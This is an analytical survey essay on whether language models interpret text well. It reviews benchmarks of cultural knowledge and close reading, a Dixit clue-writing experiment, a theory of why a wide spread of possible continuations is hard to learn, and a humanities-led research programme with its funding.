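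A values survey measures interpretation only indirectly. A model could know exactly what share of Danes favour a policy and still miss a Danish colleague's irony, or the reverse. Such surveys are still relevant because a reader needs to know what people take for granted, as with the Winograd schema about paying for college.

The survey's method resembles the hundred-person test proposed for the manager's message, but it scores only the order of the topics. A model could therefore mistake an evenly divided public for one that largely agrees and still get full marks. This would happen if it put support for three policies at 90%, 80% and 70% when the real figures were 60%, 50% and 40%.

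Tests of cultural knowledge are narrower but easier to interpret. *MSQA* (2026) has 1,064 questions from native sources in 11 language groups, chosen so that a model couldn't rely on what it knew from English. It tested 21 leading models five times each and found that strong performance across languages could hide large cultural gaps, in a pattern consistent with uneven training text. The models were often confident about unfamiliar cultures, and letting them look up information gave limited and uneven gains. *CultureScope* (2025), which covers Spanish and Chinese culture, reports that longer reasoning doesn't reliably make up for missing knowledge either. This limits the any-compute claim, because a model that has never come across the custom of leaving a door open for the dead is unlikely to work it out by thinking about the sentence for longer.

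### Close reading in eleven tasks

Close reading is the detailed study of how a passage's wording creates its meaning. Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *KRISTEVA*, turned it into a test for models, using a guide from the University of Texas at Austin that teaches students to paraphrase, observe, contextualise, analyse, argue and reflect. Their eleven tasks cover the three middle steps:

- Observing takes six tasks. The model identifies a stylistic feature, finds it in the passage, picks out its elements, says what it is for, ranks its importance and judges its effect.
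- Contextualising takes three. The model chooses relevant historical, cultural or literary background, ranks it, and explains why it matters.
- Analysing takes two. The model matches features to pieces of background and explains how they connect.

With the fisherman's story, a reader might notice the nightly repetition, think of Penelope waiting for Odysseus, and then explain what the comparison adds.

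The material came from 49 student essays on set passages in an introductory course on classical literature. Sui and colleagues dropped essays with grades below 80%, had GPT-4o extract the students' observations, and turned these into 1,331 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the wrong answers for seven of the eleven tasks. The course instructor checked that each right answer could be paired with three less reasonable ones.

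The models date from 2024 or early 2025. Guessing would score 25.5%.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion) | 53.9% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion) | 62.9% | 64.8% | 68.5% |
| OLMo-2 (7 and 13 billion) | 51.3% | | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 62.5% | | 66.0% |

Sui and colleagues report an overall score of 63.6% for the largest Gemma model and call it an exception to the rule that bigger models do better. The figure looks like a mistake, because the model's scores on the eleven tasks average 66.2% when weighted by the number of questions in each.

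Size helped in every family, but it wasn't decisive. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored highest at 69.7%, ahead of both the 70-billion-parameter Llama and GPT-4o (67.5%). Sui and colleagues suggest that Phi-4's textbook-like training data suited classroom questions. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 66.8%, slightly below GPT-4o, so more test-time compute brought no overall gain.

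The comparison with people is weak because it used only three readers, all PhD students in the humanities, and each answered a small part of the test. The headline finding, that models trail experienced readers on 10 of the 11 tasks, uses the score of whichever reader did best on each task. The readers' overall scores were 61.5%, 65.4% and 74.7%, and their average of 65.6% is below Phi-4's score. The average reader beat the best model on three tasks and tied on one. The readers also disagreed a good deal, and on one ranking task one scored 75% while the other two scored zero. These results can't show whether people were better or worse at close reading than the models of the time.

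Multiple choice may have helped the models. On the seven tasks where o1-preview wrote the wrong answers, the best models scored between 68% and 99%. On the other four, they scored between 36% and 62%. Two of those four are ranking tasks that the readers also found hard. On the remaining two, naming a feature and matching features to background, the average reader beat every model. These results fit Sui and colleagues' own worry that machine-written wrong answers make a question easier for machines.

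The format also leaves out most of what a critic does. The test supplies the options, so a model never has to find something worth saying about a passage and can't propose a reading that no student thought of. The test also omits the step called "argue", in which a reader defends an interpretation. Like the Winograd schemas, it gives no credit for noticing a second reading.

### Open answers, and who marks them

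There seem to be no published KRISTEVA scores for models from 2026. A newer test, *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), requires written answers to 236 questions by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. It was given to 17 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one question, someone says they have a lot of backstory to explain, and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man." The friend may or may not want to hear the story, and an answer gets full credit only if it explains both readings. Another question asks how a speech in *Othello* shows the hero's jealousy, although he suspects nothing at that point in the play.

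Even the strongest models struggled with ambiguity, literary style, reference and misleading assumptions. They did best on logical relations between statements and on some questions about conversation. Among models with published sizes, which ranged from about 3 to 671 billion parameters, size had no statistically significant association with the score. The two base models showed almost none of the skills, while their post-trained counterparts did much better. Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds linguistic skills piecemeal without creating a general ability to interpret.

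That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The two base models got no worked examples, so their low scores may partly reflect the format, as in the early implicature tests. The comparison by size also mixes model families and generations, and with so few models it could easily miss a moderate effect. The persistent trouble with ambiguity is more informative, because some of the strongest models of mid-2026 still have it on questions scored on noticing both readings.

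Marking open answers brings back the problem of the answer key. Each question has one ideal answer, and for literary questions the markers checked whether a model had covered the points its author thought necessary. The ideal answer on *Othello* describes the speech as unambiguously tender. A critic could object that "when I love thee not" already hints at what is coming, and it isn't clear that an answer making this point would earn full marks. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes that literary scholars write several different responses to each question as illustrations, and that markers judge an unexpected reading against the text instead of a key.

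Using models as markers makes this harder. Foster and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the models almost exactly as the human markers did, though Sol and the humans marked different sets of answers and Sol was also one of the models being ranked. Agreement on rankings can hide disagreement about unusual readings. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 26 models with human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. On a point that the regulations leave open, one examiner disagreed with the other two. None of the models sided with that examiner, and the more capable ones were, if anything, further away. This is only one legal question, and a model that gave the minority view a one-in-three chance might still mark by the majority view every time. But the result means that a panel of model judges can agree closely with each other and still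 leave out a reading that a qualified person holds.

A blind comparison of interpretive essays by people and current models would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. In the nearest substitute, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 6 essays by Korean school pupils and 24 by older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The readers had drawn up their marking scheme after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. The scheme also measures writing quality, and a well-written essay can still misread its subject.

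### Clues for some players but not all

In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) tested models on producing ambiguity. Some of the researchers belong to the humanities-led programme behind the phrase "interpretive depth". The tests used Dixit, a parlour game with surreal picture cards. One player, the storyteller, chooses a card and gives a clue to it. The other players each add a card of their own that might fit the clue, then try to pick out the storyteller's card from the shuffled set. The storyteller scores only if some of them find it and others don't. A good clue therefore has to allow more than one reading without fitting everything, and the storyteller must foresee how several people will interpret it.

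One card shows a woman in a wintry landscape. A human player's clue was "Let it go", the title of a song from the film *Frozen*, and three of the four other players found the card. The model GLM-4.6V-Flash gave the clue "A woman in a long blue cloak", which fits only that card.

The researchers took 350 rounds from a public archive of online games and had six open models write clues for the same cards. One prompt gave only the rules, while the other told the model to think about how the players would interpret the clue, prefer figurative or abstract language, and aim for two correct guesses out of four.

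Scoring clues by the game's own rule would have been too generous, because a clue wins whenever some but not all of the judges pick the right card. Four judges choosing at random among five cards would do that 59% of the time, so a meaningless clue would often win. Kommers and colleagues instead had each clue rated from 1 to 3 for calibration, where 1 is too vague, 2 suggests a plausible card but leaves doubt, and 3 points to one card with certainty. The raters also scored how literal each clue was, how figurative it was, and how much cultural knowledge a player would need. Five of the researchers rated 150 clues without knowing who had written them. Two Gemini models, which agreed with the panel about as well as its individual members did, then rated all 4,550.

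| Clue writer | Parameters | Calibration, rules only | Calibration, told to consider the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 9 billion | 2.96 | 2.21 |
| Kimi-VL | 16 billion | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 2.86 | 2.43 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 28 billion | 2.70 | 2.38 |
| Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | 2.87 | 2.42 |
| People | | 2.01 | |

Given only the rules, all six models were too specific. The second prompt helped all of them and brought Gemma 3 almost to the human level. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, and the newer Qwen model did no better than the older one.

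The raters judged, however, that 43% of the human clues needed some cultural knowledge, compared with 3.9% of the models' clues. People alluded to songs, films, poets and stock phrases, while the models described the picture or, with the second prompt, wrote vague poetic lines such as "Lost in quiet contemplation". The second prompt did not significantly change the number of cultural references. The models' clues also resembled each other more than people's did, much as chatbots' answers to open-ended requests do.

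Part of this difference comes from the set-up. Human storytellers choose their card, often with a clue already in mind, but the models had to write about a card they were given. The second prompt invited allusions but didn't explicitly ask for one, and the researchers had switched off extended reasoning. A model that never writes "Let it go" might still recognise the song if someone else used it as a clue. The experiment therefore shows more about how these models write by default than about how they read.

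Kommers and colleagues chose lightweight models that fit on a single processor, and they leave the effect of size open. They ask whether Claude Fable 5 would have the same trouble. Since Gemma 3 already came close to human calibration, they think larger models could probably manage the game, and they suggest making it harder with more decoy cards. Their results give less reason to expect that larger models will also use more cultural references, because Gemma 3 was the best-calibrated model under both prompts, yet its clues needed no more cultural knowledge than the others'.

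## 2026: why a wide choice of continuations is hard to learn

A good Dixit clue leaves several cards possible, but the models' clues tended to point to only one. Pretraining poses a related problem, because most texts can continue in several ways and a model has to learn how likely each one is. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that learning these probabilities gets harder as the number of possible continuations grows. If so, models need more scale for passages that leave a lot open than for passages with an obvious next word.

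They use "ambiguity" to mean any spread of probability over many tokens, and they warn in a footnote that this is broader than the linguistic sense. After "the cat sat on the", the next word could be "mat", "floor" or "couch". A linguist wouldn't call the phrase ambiguous, because it has only one reading, so "spread" is the less confusing term.

### How a model turns a text into a prediction

Most of the network, which Zucchet and colleagues call the backbone, converts the text so far (the context) into an embedding, which is a list of h numbers. The final layer has a list of h numbers for each of the d tokens in the vocabulary, so it has h × d parameters. It scores each token by comparing the embedding with that token's list, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax.

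The theory mainly covers this final layer and simplifies the text by assuming that the token after a context is one of k tokens, each with probability 1/k. If k is 1, the next token is certain. Real probabilities are uneven, so for the experiments the researchers use an effective number of tokens, calculated like the effective number of ideas in Schaeffer's study of chatbot answers.

### Four costs of a larger k

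Storage is the simplest cost. The final layer keeps its predictions for every context in the same parameters, as if someone had written them all on one sheet of paper. When it retrieves one prediction, it gets the right scores plus some interference from all the others. A context with k possible tokens affects k scores, so it causes about k times as much interference. The number of contexts that the layer can store is therefore proportional to

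hd/k

Zucchet and colleagues also prove that no other way of setting the parameters does much better. In practice the penalty was milder. A trained layer with 16,384 parameters could store about 1,030 contexts with four possible tokens each, or 385 with sixteen, so quadrupling the number of possible tokens cut capacity by a factor of 2.7 rather than 4.

The embedding's size matters for a geometric reason. Each token's list of numbers is a point in a space with h dimensions, and the embedding defines a direction in that space. The tokens whose points lie furthest in that direction get the highest scores. To make k tokens equally likely and exclude the rest, exactly those k tokens' points have to tie for furthest.

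*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives an example of how this can fail. The points for "king", "queen", "woman" and "man" form a parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners. The scores of "king" and "woman" therefore always have the same total as those of "queen" and "man". If "king" and "woman" both score 5, the other two also average 5, so at least one of them is at least as likely as the two intended words.

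With more dimensions, the points can avoid such arrangements. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) had shown that a small embedding can't represent every possible set of probabilities. Zucchet and colleagues give an exact threshold for their simplified case, in which a layer can represent every choice of k tokens only if

h ≥ 2k

This assumes a backbone that can produce a perfect embedding. If the embedding may be slightly off, the number of dimensions needed is larger, but still roughly proportional to k. The exact threshold is low compared with the number of dimensions in real models. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 has 5,120 dimensions, enough for a k of 2,560. But training puts similar words close together, which isn't the ideal arrangement.

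A wide spread of continuations also slows learning, because each training text shows only one of them. If ten tokens are equally likely, each appears a tenth as often as a certain token would. When k tokens are equally likely, the loss (the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's) falls at a rate of 1/k early in training. Later, the loss is about k/t, where t is training time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). With a vocabulary of 50,000 and t at 1,000, the loss is about 0.001 for one token, 0.002 for two and 0.010 for ten.

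Only part of this difficulty comes from neural networks. Estimating the probabilities by counting would also give an error proportional to k divided by the number of samples. Even seeing all ten tokens at least once takes 29 samples on average.

The last cost is noise. Suppose "mat" and "floor" are equally likely and the model already gives each 50%. The next training text contains only one of them, say "mat", so training raises "mat" and lowers "floor", and a later text may do the reverse. The probabilities never quite settle, and in the long run this adds to the loss an average of

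(k − 1)/(4k)

For two tokens that is 0.125, the loss of a model that assigns them probabilities of 74% and 26% when they are equally likely. But the formula is for a learning rate of 1, and the noise shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. At 0.01, the equivalent probabilities are only 52.5% and 47.5%. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the formula is more useful for comparing values of k than for predicting the error of a real model.

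| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts the layer can store, relative to k = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Smallest embedding for exact representation | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Early learning speed, relative to k = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Loss late in training, relative to k = 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Noise floor at a learning rate of 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.225 |

The noise floor can't exceed 0.25, so the second possible token alone accounts for half of the maximum. The other difficulties keep growing in proportion to k, as long as k is small compared with the vocabulary.

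Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found, in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, that models learn slowly when probability is concentrated on a few tokens. They trained small one-layer networks to imitate another network's probabilities over 128 outputs. When those probabilities were nearly even, the loss fell fast. When they were concentrated, halving the loss took about eight times as much training. This is compatible with the finding that a wide choice of continuations is hard to learn, though it seems to say the opposite, because even ten tokens out of a vocabulary of 50,000 are a concentrated distribution. In Zucchet's storage theory, an almost completely even distribution also needs little storage, and the hardest case is a choice among half the vocabulary.

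### A small model with known answers

To test the theory on whole models, the researchers needed text with known probabilities. They counted three-word sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used the counts to generate new text in which each word depends only on the two before it. They therefore knew the true next-word probabilities for about 1.1 million word pairs. They trained a 4-million-parameter transformer, the standard design for language models, on about 100 million tokens of this text.

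Among equally common word pairs, the model's predictions were worse when more words could follow. It gave some probability to words that never follow, so its predictions were more spread out than the true distribution. The AmbiEnt researchers had feared a different failure, that larger models would stick to common interpretations. If a chatbot always settles on the most likely reading, the cause may be post-training or a rule that always picks the most likely token, but this experiment gives no reason to think the cause is pretraining.

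The researchers also changed one thing at a time:

- More parameters helped about equally whether few or many words could follow, though the benefit levelled off in the largest models. More training steps also helped across the board.
- Larger embeddings helped where many words could follow and made almost no difference where the next word was certain.
- Training on the true probabilities, instead of one sampled word at a time, also helped mainly where many words could follow.

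The embedding result supports the case for scale, because developers normally widen the embedding when they build a larger model. The test is informative only up to 256 dimensions, the width of this model's backbone. The gain from true probabilities is harder to get in practice, because an author writes only one continuation and nobody knows how likely the others were. A small model can learn from a larger model's probabilities instead, but it also copies the larger model's mistakes.

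Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, varied the same quantity in much larger models. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters with the same backbone on 11 billion tokens, and restricted the final layer to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. Every increase lowered the loss. The widest model reached the narrowest model's final loss after only 700 million tokens. Godey and Artzi didn't separate contexts by the spread of their continuations, so the gain could have come from any kind of text.

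Their explanation has more to do with how models learn than with what they can represent. Training sends an error signal back from the final layer to the rest of the network, and they found that a narrow layer removes 95% to 99% of that signal by one measure. In a made-up language where every sequence repeats a single symbol, models failed to learn the pattern once the vocabulary was large enough, although they could have represented it. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, tested the explanation by narrowing only the returning signal and leaving the predictions unchanged. His experiments did not show that the compression in an ordinary model is harmful, and he points out that the "lost" part still trains the final layer. Researchers still dispute why a wider layer helps.

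### One OLMo model marked against another

The true probabilities of natural text are unknown, so Zucchet and colleagues used the predictions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 in their place and measured how much the 1-billion-parameter version's predictions differed at 51.2 million positions in ordinary training text. Neither model had been post-trained. Because long contexts hardly ever repeat word for word, the researchers estimated how common each context was by counting others with similar embeddings.

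Among contexts that were about equally common, the small model's predictions differed more from the large model's when the large model's were more spread out. The correlation between this difference and the effective number of tokens reached about 0.61, but it was weaker for contexts of medium frequency.

The obvious weakness is that OLMo-2 13B's predictions aren't the true probabilities, as the researchers acknowledge. The model may spread its probability over ten names because any of them could follow, or because it hasn't learned which one is right. By the researchers' theory, its predictions should also be least accurate where the true spread is widest, which is where the comparison most needs a reliable standard. And because the two models come from the same family, they may share mistakes that comparing them can't reveal.

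The frequency estimate is also shaky. On the researchers' artificial text, it correlated well with the true counts across positions (0.86). The correlation fell to 0.30 when each distinct context counted only once, which gave rare contexts more weight.

A 7-billion-parameter version came closer to the large model overall. It improved most on common contexts with few possible continuations, which suggests that extra size helps with the easy cases first. This result could also just mean that models of similar size make similar predictions.

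### Does scale remove the problem?

Zucchet and colleagues conclude that scale mitigates the problem, but "only asymptotically", meaning that the error keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. The same is true of the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula and of the loss on a context with only one possible continuation, which is about 1/t in their theory. The value of k affects how long it takes to reach a given accuracy. A context with ten equally likely tokens needs about ten times as much training as one with a single possible token, and developers have scaled models up by far more than tenfold since GPT-2.

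That extra training helps less with contexts that stay rare no matter how much text a developer collects. Zucchet and colleagues expect the problem to matter most for the part of language that even the largest models haven't learned, and for fine-tuning on material unlike the pretraining text. They didn't test any model above 13 billion parameters, so it's unknown how much error remains in current models.

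Real language also has structure that the theory leaves out. In the OLMo comparison, the two models made very similar predictions in some very rare contexts, often because the same phrase had appeared earlier in the document and a model could copy what came next. Synonyms can also help, since a model that has learned how "couch" behaves needn't learn "sofa" from scratch. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a wide spread slows memorising, which gives general solutions more time to develop. If that is right, the theory overstates the difficulty for ordinary text.

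### Merging "mango" and "papaya"

A month later, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) published a seemingly contrary result in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*. They found that ambiguity and underspecification generally did not harm the performance of small language models.

The researchers merged pairs of words into invented ones in a collection of recipes and in the TinyStories collection. To create ambiguity, they merged unrelated words, so that "structure" and "marmalade" became "structalade". To create underspecification, they merged similar words, so that "mango" and "papaya" became "papango", which leaves open which fruit it is. They made up to 50 such words for each collection and replaced either all or half of the occurrences of the original words. Then they trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch three times on each version.

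With full replacement, the models predicted the next token more accurately than models trained on the original text, and the gain was significant once there were 20 invented words. The gain closely followed the fall in the type-token ratio (the number of different tokens divided by the total number). When half of the original words stayed in the text, accuracy didn't change significantly.

This doesn't refute the curse of ambiguity, because the two studies mean almost opposite things by "ambiguity". Suppose a recipe could continue with either "mango" or "papaya". Once Regneri and colleagues merge the two words into "papango", only that word can follow, so k falls from 2 to 1. The merged word is less specific, but the next token is easier to predict, so Zucchet's theory would imply an improvement. The merged word is also more common than either original, whereas Zucchet's team compared contexts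 of similar frequency.

They also scored the models differently. Regneri and colleagues relied mainly on accuracy, which depends only on the likeliest token, so a model could be very wrong about the odds without losing any accuracy. If two tokens are equally likely, a model that gives them 50% each and one that gives them 90% and 10% will both be right half the time, but the KL divergence is 0 for the first model and 0.51 for the second.

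Some of the gain may have come from how the models split up words. "Structalade" was not in the tokeniser's vocabulary, so it was broken into pieces, and the pieces after the first are easy to predict.

Their more detailed results fit better with the idea that ambiguity makes prediction harder. Accuracy was significantly lower on batches containing merged unrelated words than on other batches, but not on those containing merged similar words. A model given the merged word "structalade" has to work out whether the text is about buildings or food before it can predict what comes next. The batches contain different passages, so their subject matter may explain part of the gap.

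The models could often work out the meaning of an ambiguous word. When a sentence mentioned both "structalade" and "marmalade", the network's activity in the middle layers moved towards its activity for "marmalade" alone. For underspecified words like "papango", mentioning one of the fruits made no difference. Regneri and colleagues suggest that a model has to resolve an ambiguous word but can leave an underspecified one as it is. They add that "papango" may be so close to both fruits that their method couldn't detect a change.

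### From tokens to readings

Neither study measures whether a model represents several possible readings of a text at once. The same reading can be worded in many ways, some of which also fit other readings. For example, if someone asks a model what the manager meant by "Leave the door open for him", the answer could begin with "She" whether it explains the phrase literally or figuratively. A model that predicts "She" with certainty may therefore represent both readings or only one.

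The number of wordings can even make the less likely reading look more likely. Suppose the job offer is twice as likely as the office door, but there are five equally likely ways to begin an explanation of the job offer and only one for the door. Each of the five then has a probability of 13%, and the one for the door has 33%. A program that always picks the most likely token would answer "the office door", although the model gives the job offer twice the probability. The effective number of tokens is 5.5, while the effective number of readings is only 1.89, so the spread of tokens makes the model's task look harder than tracking two readings needs to be.

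To calculate the probability of a reading from token probabilities, a researcher has to decide which answers express that reading, then add up their probabilities. Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023) avoided much of this difficulty by having models translate ambiguous sentences into logical formulas, with a separate formula for each meaning. Large pretrained models captured the distribution of meanings poorly without deliberate instruction, but did well when their input showed the ambiguity. Those models are now old, and there isn't a logical formula for each thing the fisherman's wife might mean.

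It also isn't known whether models miss second readings where the next token is hardest to predict. Liu and colleagues built AmbiEnt around what one sentence implies about another, so a model could fail their test even if it predicted every next token well. A direct test would be to take sentences with two readings, vary the number of ways to express each reading, and check whether the model's odds for the readings stay the same. No such experiment seems to have been published.

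## 2025 to 2026: the case for other research directions and the case for more scale

The fullest argument for funding experiments on readings rather than tokens comes from the humanities-led programme that made "interpretive depth" a current phrase. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published the programme's white paper, *Doing AI Differently* (Hemment, Kommers and colleagues, 2025), on 31 July 2025. The paper argues that the humanities, the arts and the qualitative social sciences should help design AI systems instead of commenting on finished ones. About 50 people contributed to it, including literary scholars, computer scientists and an artist.

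### The diagnosis and the three directions

For most of the field's history, AI systems produced numbers or worked in narrow domains, but language models take in and produce text. Hemment and colleagues call this change the "qualitative turn". They think the usual tests don't work when a task has no agreed right answer, and that critics and historians already have methods for such cases. They also worry about homogenisation. Most of the money goes to deep neural networks and reinforcement learning, with similar training data, so many products share the same blind spots. Finally, they are concerned that working with AI will change how people think, and that systems built only to be efficient assistants may weaken people's own abilities.

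They propose three lines of research. One is "interpretive technologies", systems that represent several valid perspectives on a subject. To build them, researchers would train models on differing interpretations of the same material, give them more information about cultural and historical settings, and design displays that show uncertainty. Such a system might present three readings of the fisherman's wife, as hope, habit or reproach, with the evidence for each.

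The white paper uses "alternative architectures" broadly, counting data, training, evaluation and deployment as part of a system's architecture. It mentions combinations of neural networks with symbolic logic, and ways of learning that don't depend on minimising a loss, but doesn't put forward a particular design. Its main proposal is new benchmarks that would reward engineers for building something different.

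"Human-AI ensembles" are groups of people and AI systems working together, instead of one user with one assistant. In the healthcare example, patients review and annotate a listening system's transcript of their appointment, so that the record includes their own account. This could improve care even if the model gets no better at interpretation, since the patient does the interpreting.

Hemment and colleagues call the research high-risk because much of interpretation is hard to formalize, and they doubt that all of it should be automated. They also warn that a system that understands cultural meaning well could manipulate people more effectively. Their evidence for the diagnosis is weak. They claim that the lack of interpretive ability causes "measurable deployment failures", but their case studies on climate, healthcare and engineering give no failure rates and don't compare an interpretive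 system with an ordinary one.

### Where £20 million would go

The white paper estimates the cost at £10 million to £20 million over five years and splits the work into five strands. The totals in the table come from multiplying out the paper's figures per laboratory and per year.

| Strand | Cost over five years | Target for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and tests for interpretation | £3m to £5m | Four demonstrator projects funded and launched |
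| Two or three laboratories for new designs | £1.5m to £3m | None (prototypes by 2028) |
| Human-AI ensembles | £1.5m to £2m | Pilot models and frameworks |
| Fellowships and exchanges with industry | £4m to £6m | None (a network of over 50 people by 2030) |
| Online platform, residencies and teaching | £2.5m to £3.75m | A live platform and programme of events |

The strands add up to between £12.5 million and £19.75 million, which agrees with the overall estimate. About half of the money would go on people and shared infrastructure. The first strand, which bears most directly on whether models can interpret, would get about a quarter.

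### What has been funded and built

The UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council and its Canadian counterpart have run one round of funding for this work through a "sandpit", a workshop where researchers who may never have met form teams and draft proposals. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British council's parent body, published the first call, *Expressions of interest*, which offered 60 places at a three-day meeting in Montreal in February 2026 and up to four grants. A later UKRI call for attendees, *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpits*, raised the number of grants to five.

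Each British team can claim 80% of costs of up to £156,250, and its Canadian partners can receive up to CAD 200,000. Five grants would therefore cost the two councils £625,000 and CAD 1 million, which is somewhat over £1 million in total, or about a tenth of the white paper's lower estimate. The round covers only interpretive technologies. Each team must produce at least one of several outputs, such as a test of interpretive depth, a way of fine-tuning a model to represent several perspectives, or a component that handles ambiguity in an existing model. These budgets are too small to pretrain a large model, and UKRI doesn't expect the projects to redesign AI systems fundamentally.

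Applications closed on 28 May 2026, and the projects had to start by 1 October. The programme may therefore have met its target of launching four demonstrators in 2026, but the projects last 18 months, so their main results are unlikely before 2028. The funders don't seem to have published a list of winners. Canada's public register of grants has an entry for SSHRC's *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpit* from January 2026, but it is for CAD 4,000 and supports taking part in the sandpit, not a project. (SSHRC is the Canadian council.)

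The white paper also included a promise to have "technical foundations" in place by 2026. The public results so far are mostly papers, including the Dixit experiment. This is a slow start, but not a surprising one, since the programme has a tenth of the funding requested.

Private funding is larger but mostly has a different aim. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has given $11 million to 23 teams working on AI and the humanities, according to Seven Seas Media's *Humanities Artificial Intelligence Research Gets $11M Boost*. Much of that work applies AI to ancient texts, films and archaeological sites, although the scheme also aims to improve AI with ideas from the humanities. Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and AI Virtual Institute Development Awards* (2026) lists 11 teams with short development projects. One team, which includes the white paper contributor Hoyt Long, uses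 the limits of generative AI to study human storytelling.

### Interpretation as something to evaluate

The programme's clearest contribution to the scaling dispute is an account of what a test should measure. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) base this account on hermeneutics, the study of how people interpret things and justify their interpretations. The central idea of hermeneutics is the hermeneutic circle. For example, a reader uses the whole poem to understand a line, then uses the line to revise her view of the poem, and so on.

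They name three challenges that a system faces when it produces cultural material:

- Situatedness means that every interpretation comes from some point of view. A reader of *Huckleberry Finn* today has a different relation to the book from an American reader in the nineteenth century.
- Plurality is the coexistence of several valid interpretations.
- Ambiguity, in their sense, is broader than a sentence with two readings. A reader's background can connect with a text in so many ways that interpretations will conflict, and no amount of searching would produce a final one. A feminist or postcolonial reading makes the search manageable by deciding beforehand which features matter.

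Kommers and colleagues argue that language models already "do" interpretation, though not as people do. They compare the hermeneutic circle to self-attention, the mechanism that relates each token in a transformer to the others. They also note that a model chooses its words from a range of probabilities, which preserves uncertainty. These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't predict how well a model will interpret a text.

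Their three principles for evaluation are more useful. A benchmark should run over several exchanges instead of scoring one answer, include the people who use the system, and measure the cultural context as well as the output. They ran no experiment of their own, but they find parts of this approach in existing tests. In one, people came to see the chatbot as a social being only after several turns of conversation. Another uses more than 10,000 human annotations of cultural expectations.

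A test that followed all three principles could use the fisherman's story. Researchers would give the story to two equal groups of readers, one from a village where families leave a door open for the dead and one from a city where nobody has heard of the custom. Each reader would write down an interpretation and the reasons for it, and a panel would sort the answers. The researchers would then describe each group to the model and ask it to predict how that group's interpretations would divide.

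| | Hope | Ritual for the dead | Reproach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village readers | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| City readers | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Model's forecast for both groups | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The model's forecast is exactly right for the two groups combined, so pooling the readers would have given it a perfect score for plurality. But it misplaces 25% of the readers in each group, so it fails on situatedness.

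In the next exchange, a reader points out that the wife gave away her husband's boots earlier in the story. That should lower the model's estimate for hope and leave the other two readings plausible. In a control conversation, the reader insists that hope is wrong but offers no evidence, and a good model would keep its estimate. Finally, half of the readers discuss the story with the model before they write, and half don't. If everyone who talked to the model arrives at the same interpretation, it has made its users' readings less varied, however complete its own list was.

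To learn how scale affects the results, researchers would run the test on several sizes of one model, all trained with the same recipe. Even then, the percentages would measure only how popular a reading is, and the best interpretation may be one that only one reader in fifty thinks of. Judges would also have to assess the reasons given for each reading, and researchers would have to record where the judges disagree.

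### When a smaller model is the better tool

In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2026), Klein, Martin and colleagues, a separate group of humanities scholars, claim that "bigger models are not always better models", the fourth of the paper's eight claims. They note that more data, parameters and computing power may not make output more accurate, and they cite two studies. One is the Inverse Scaling Prize paper, but a larger model later reversed the decline in performance on more than half of its tasks. The other, by Zhou and colleagues (2024), found that larger and more heavily tuned models avoided fewer questions and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. Neither study shows that small models interpret better.

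Their examples make a stronger case. The literary scholar Ted Underwood and his collaborators are training a model only on English writing from the nineteenth century, to run counterfactual experiments about the past. A general model is also trained on later writing, so if asked how someone in 1850 would have understood the fisherman's wife, it might draw on twentieth-century ideas about grief. But the advantage comes from the choice of texts, and a larger model trained on the same period might do better if enough text survives. Klein and colleagues recommend that researchers first ask whether a small model would suit the task and, if so, involve experts in the subject. This is sensible advice about choosing tools, and someone who believes in scale could accept it.

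They also reject the idea of a single universal intelligence, because no one can have complete knowledge of human experience. This counts against treating any model's reading as final, but a larger model might still give a better range of partial readings.

The humanities scholars don't all agree on whether models interpret at all. The first provocation is that models make words but people make meaning, while *Computational Hermeneutics* says that models do a kind of interpretation. Meredith Martin and Maria Antoniak co-wrote both papers. The positions are compatible if "doing interpretation" means producing text that reflects choices about context, while the reader still decides what the text means.

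### Has progress levelled off?

Hemment and colleagues link the white paper's second direction to a claim that new models "often deliver only marginal improvements" and that many in the field recognise a plateau. They cite no source. The claim of a plateau also appears in the funder's publicity, where UKRI's *Shaping AI design through the humanities* offers technical researchers "pathways beyond current technical plateaus".

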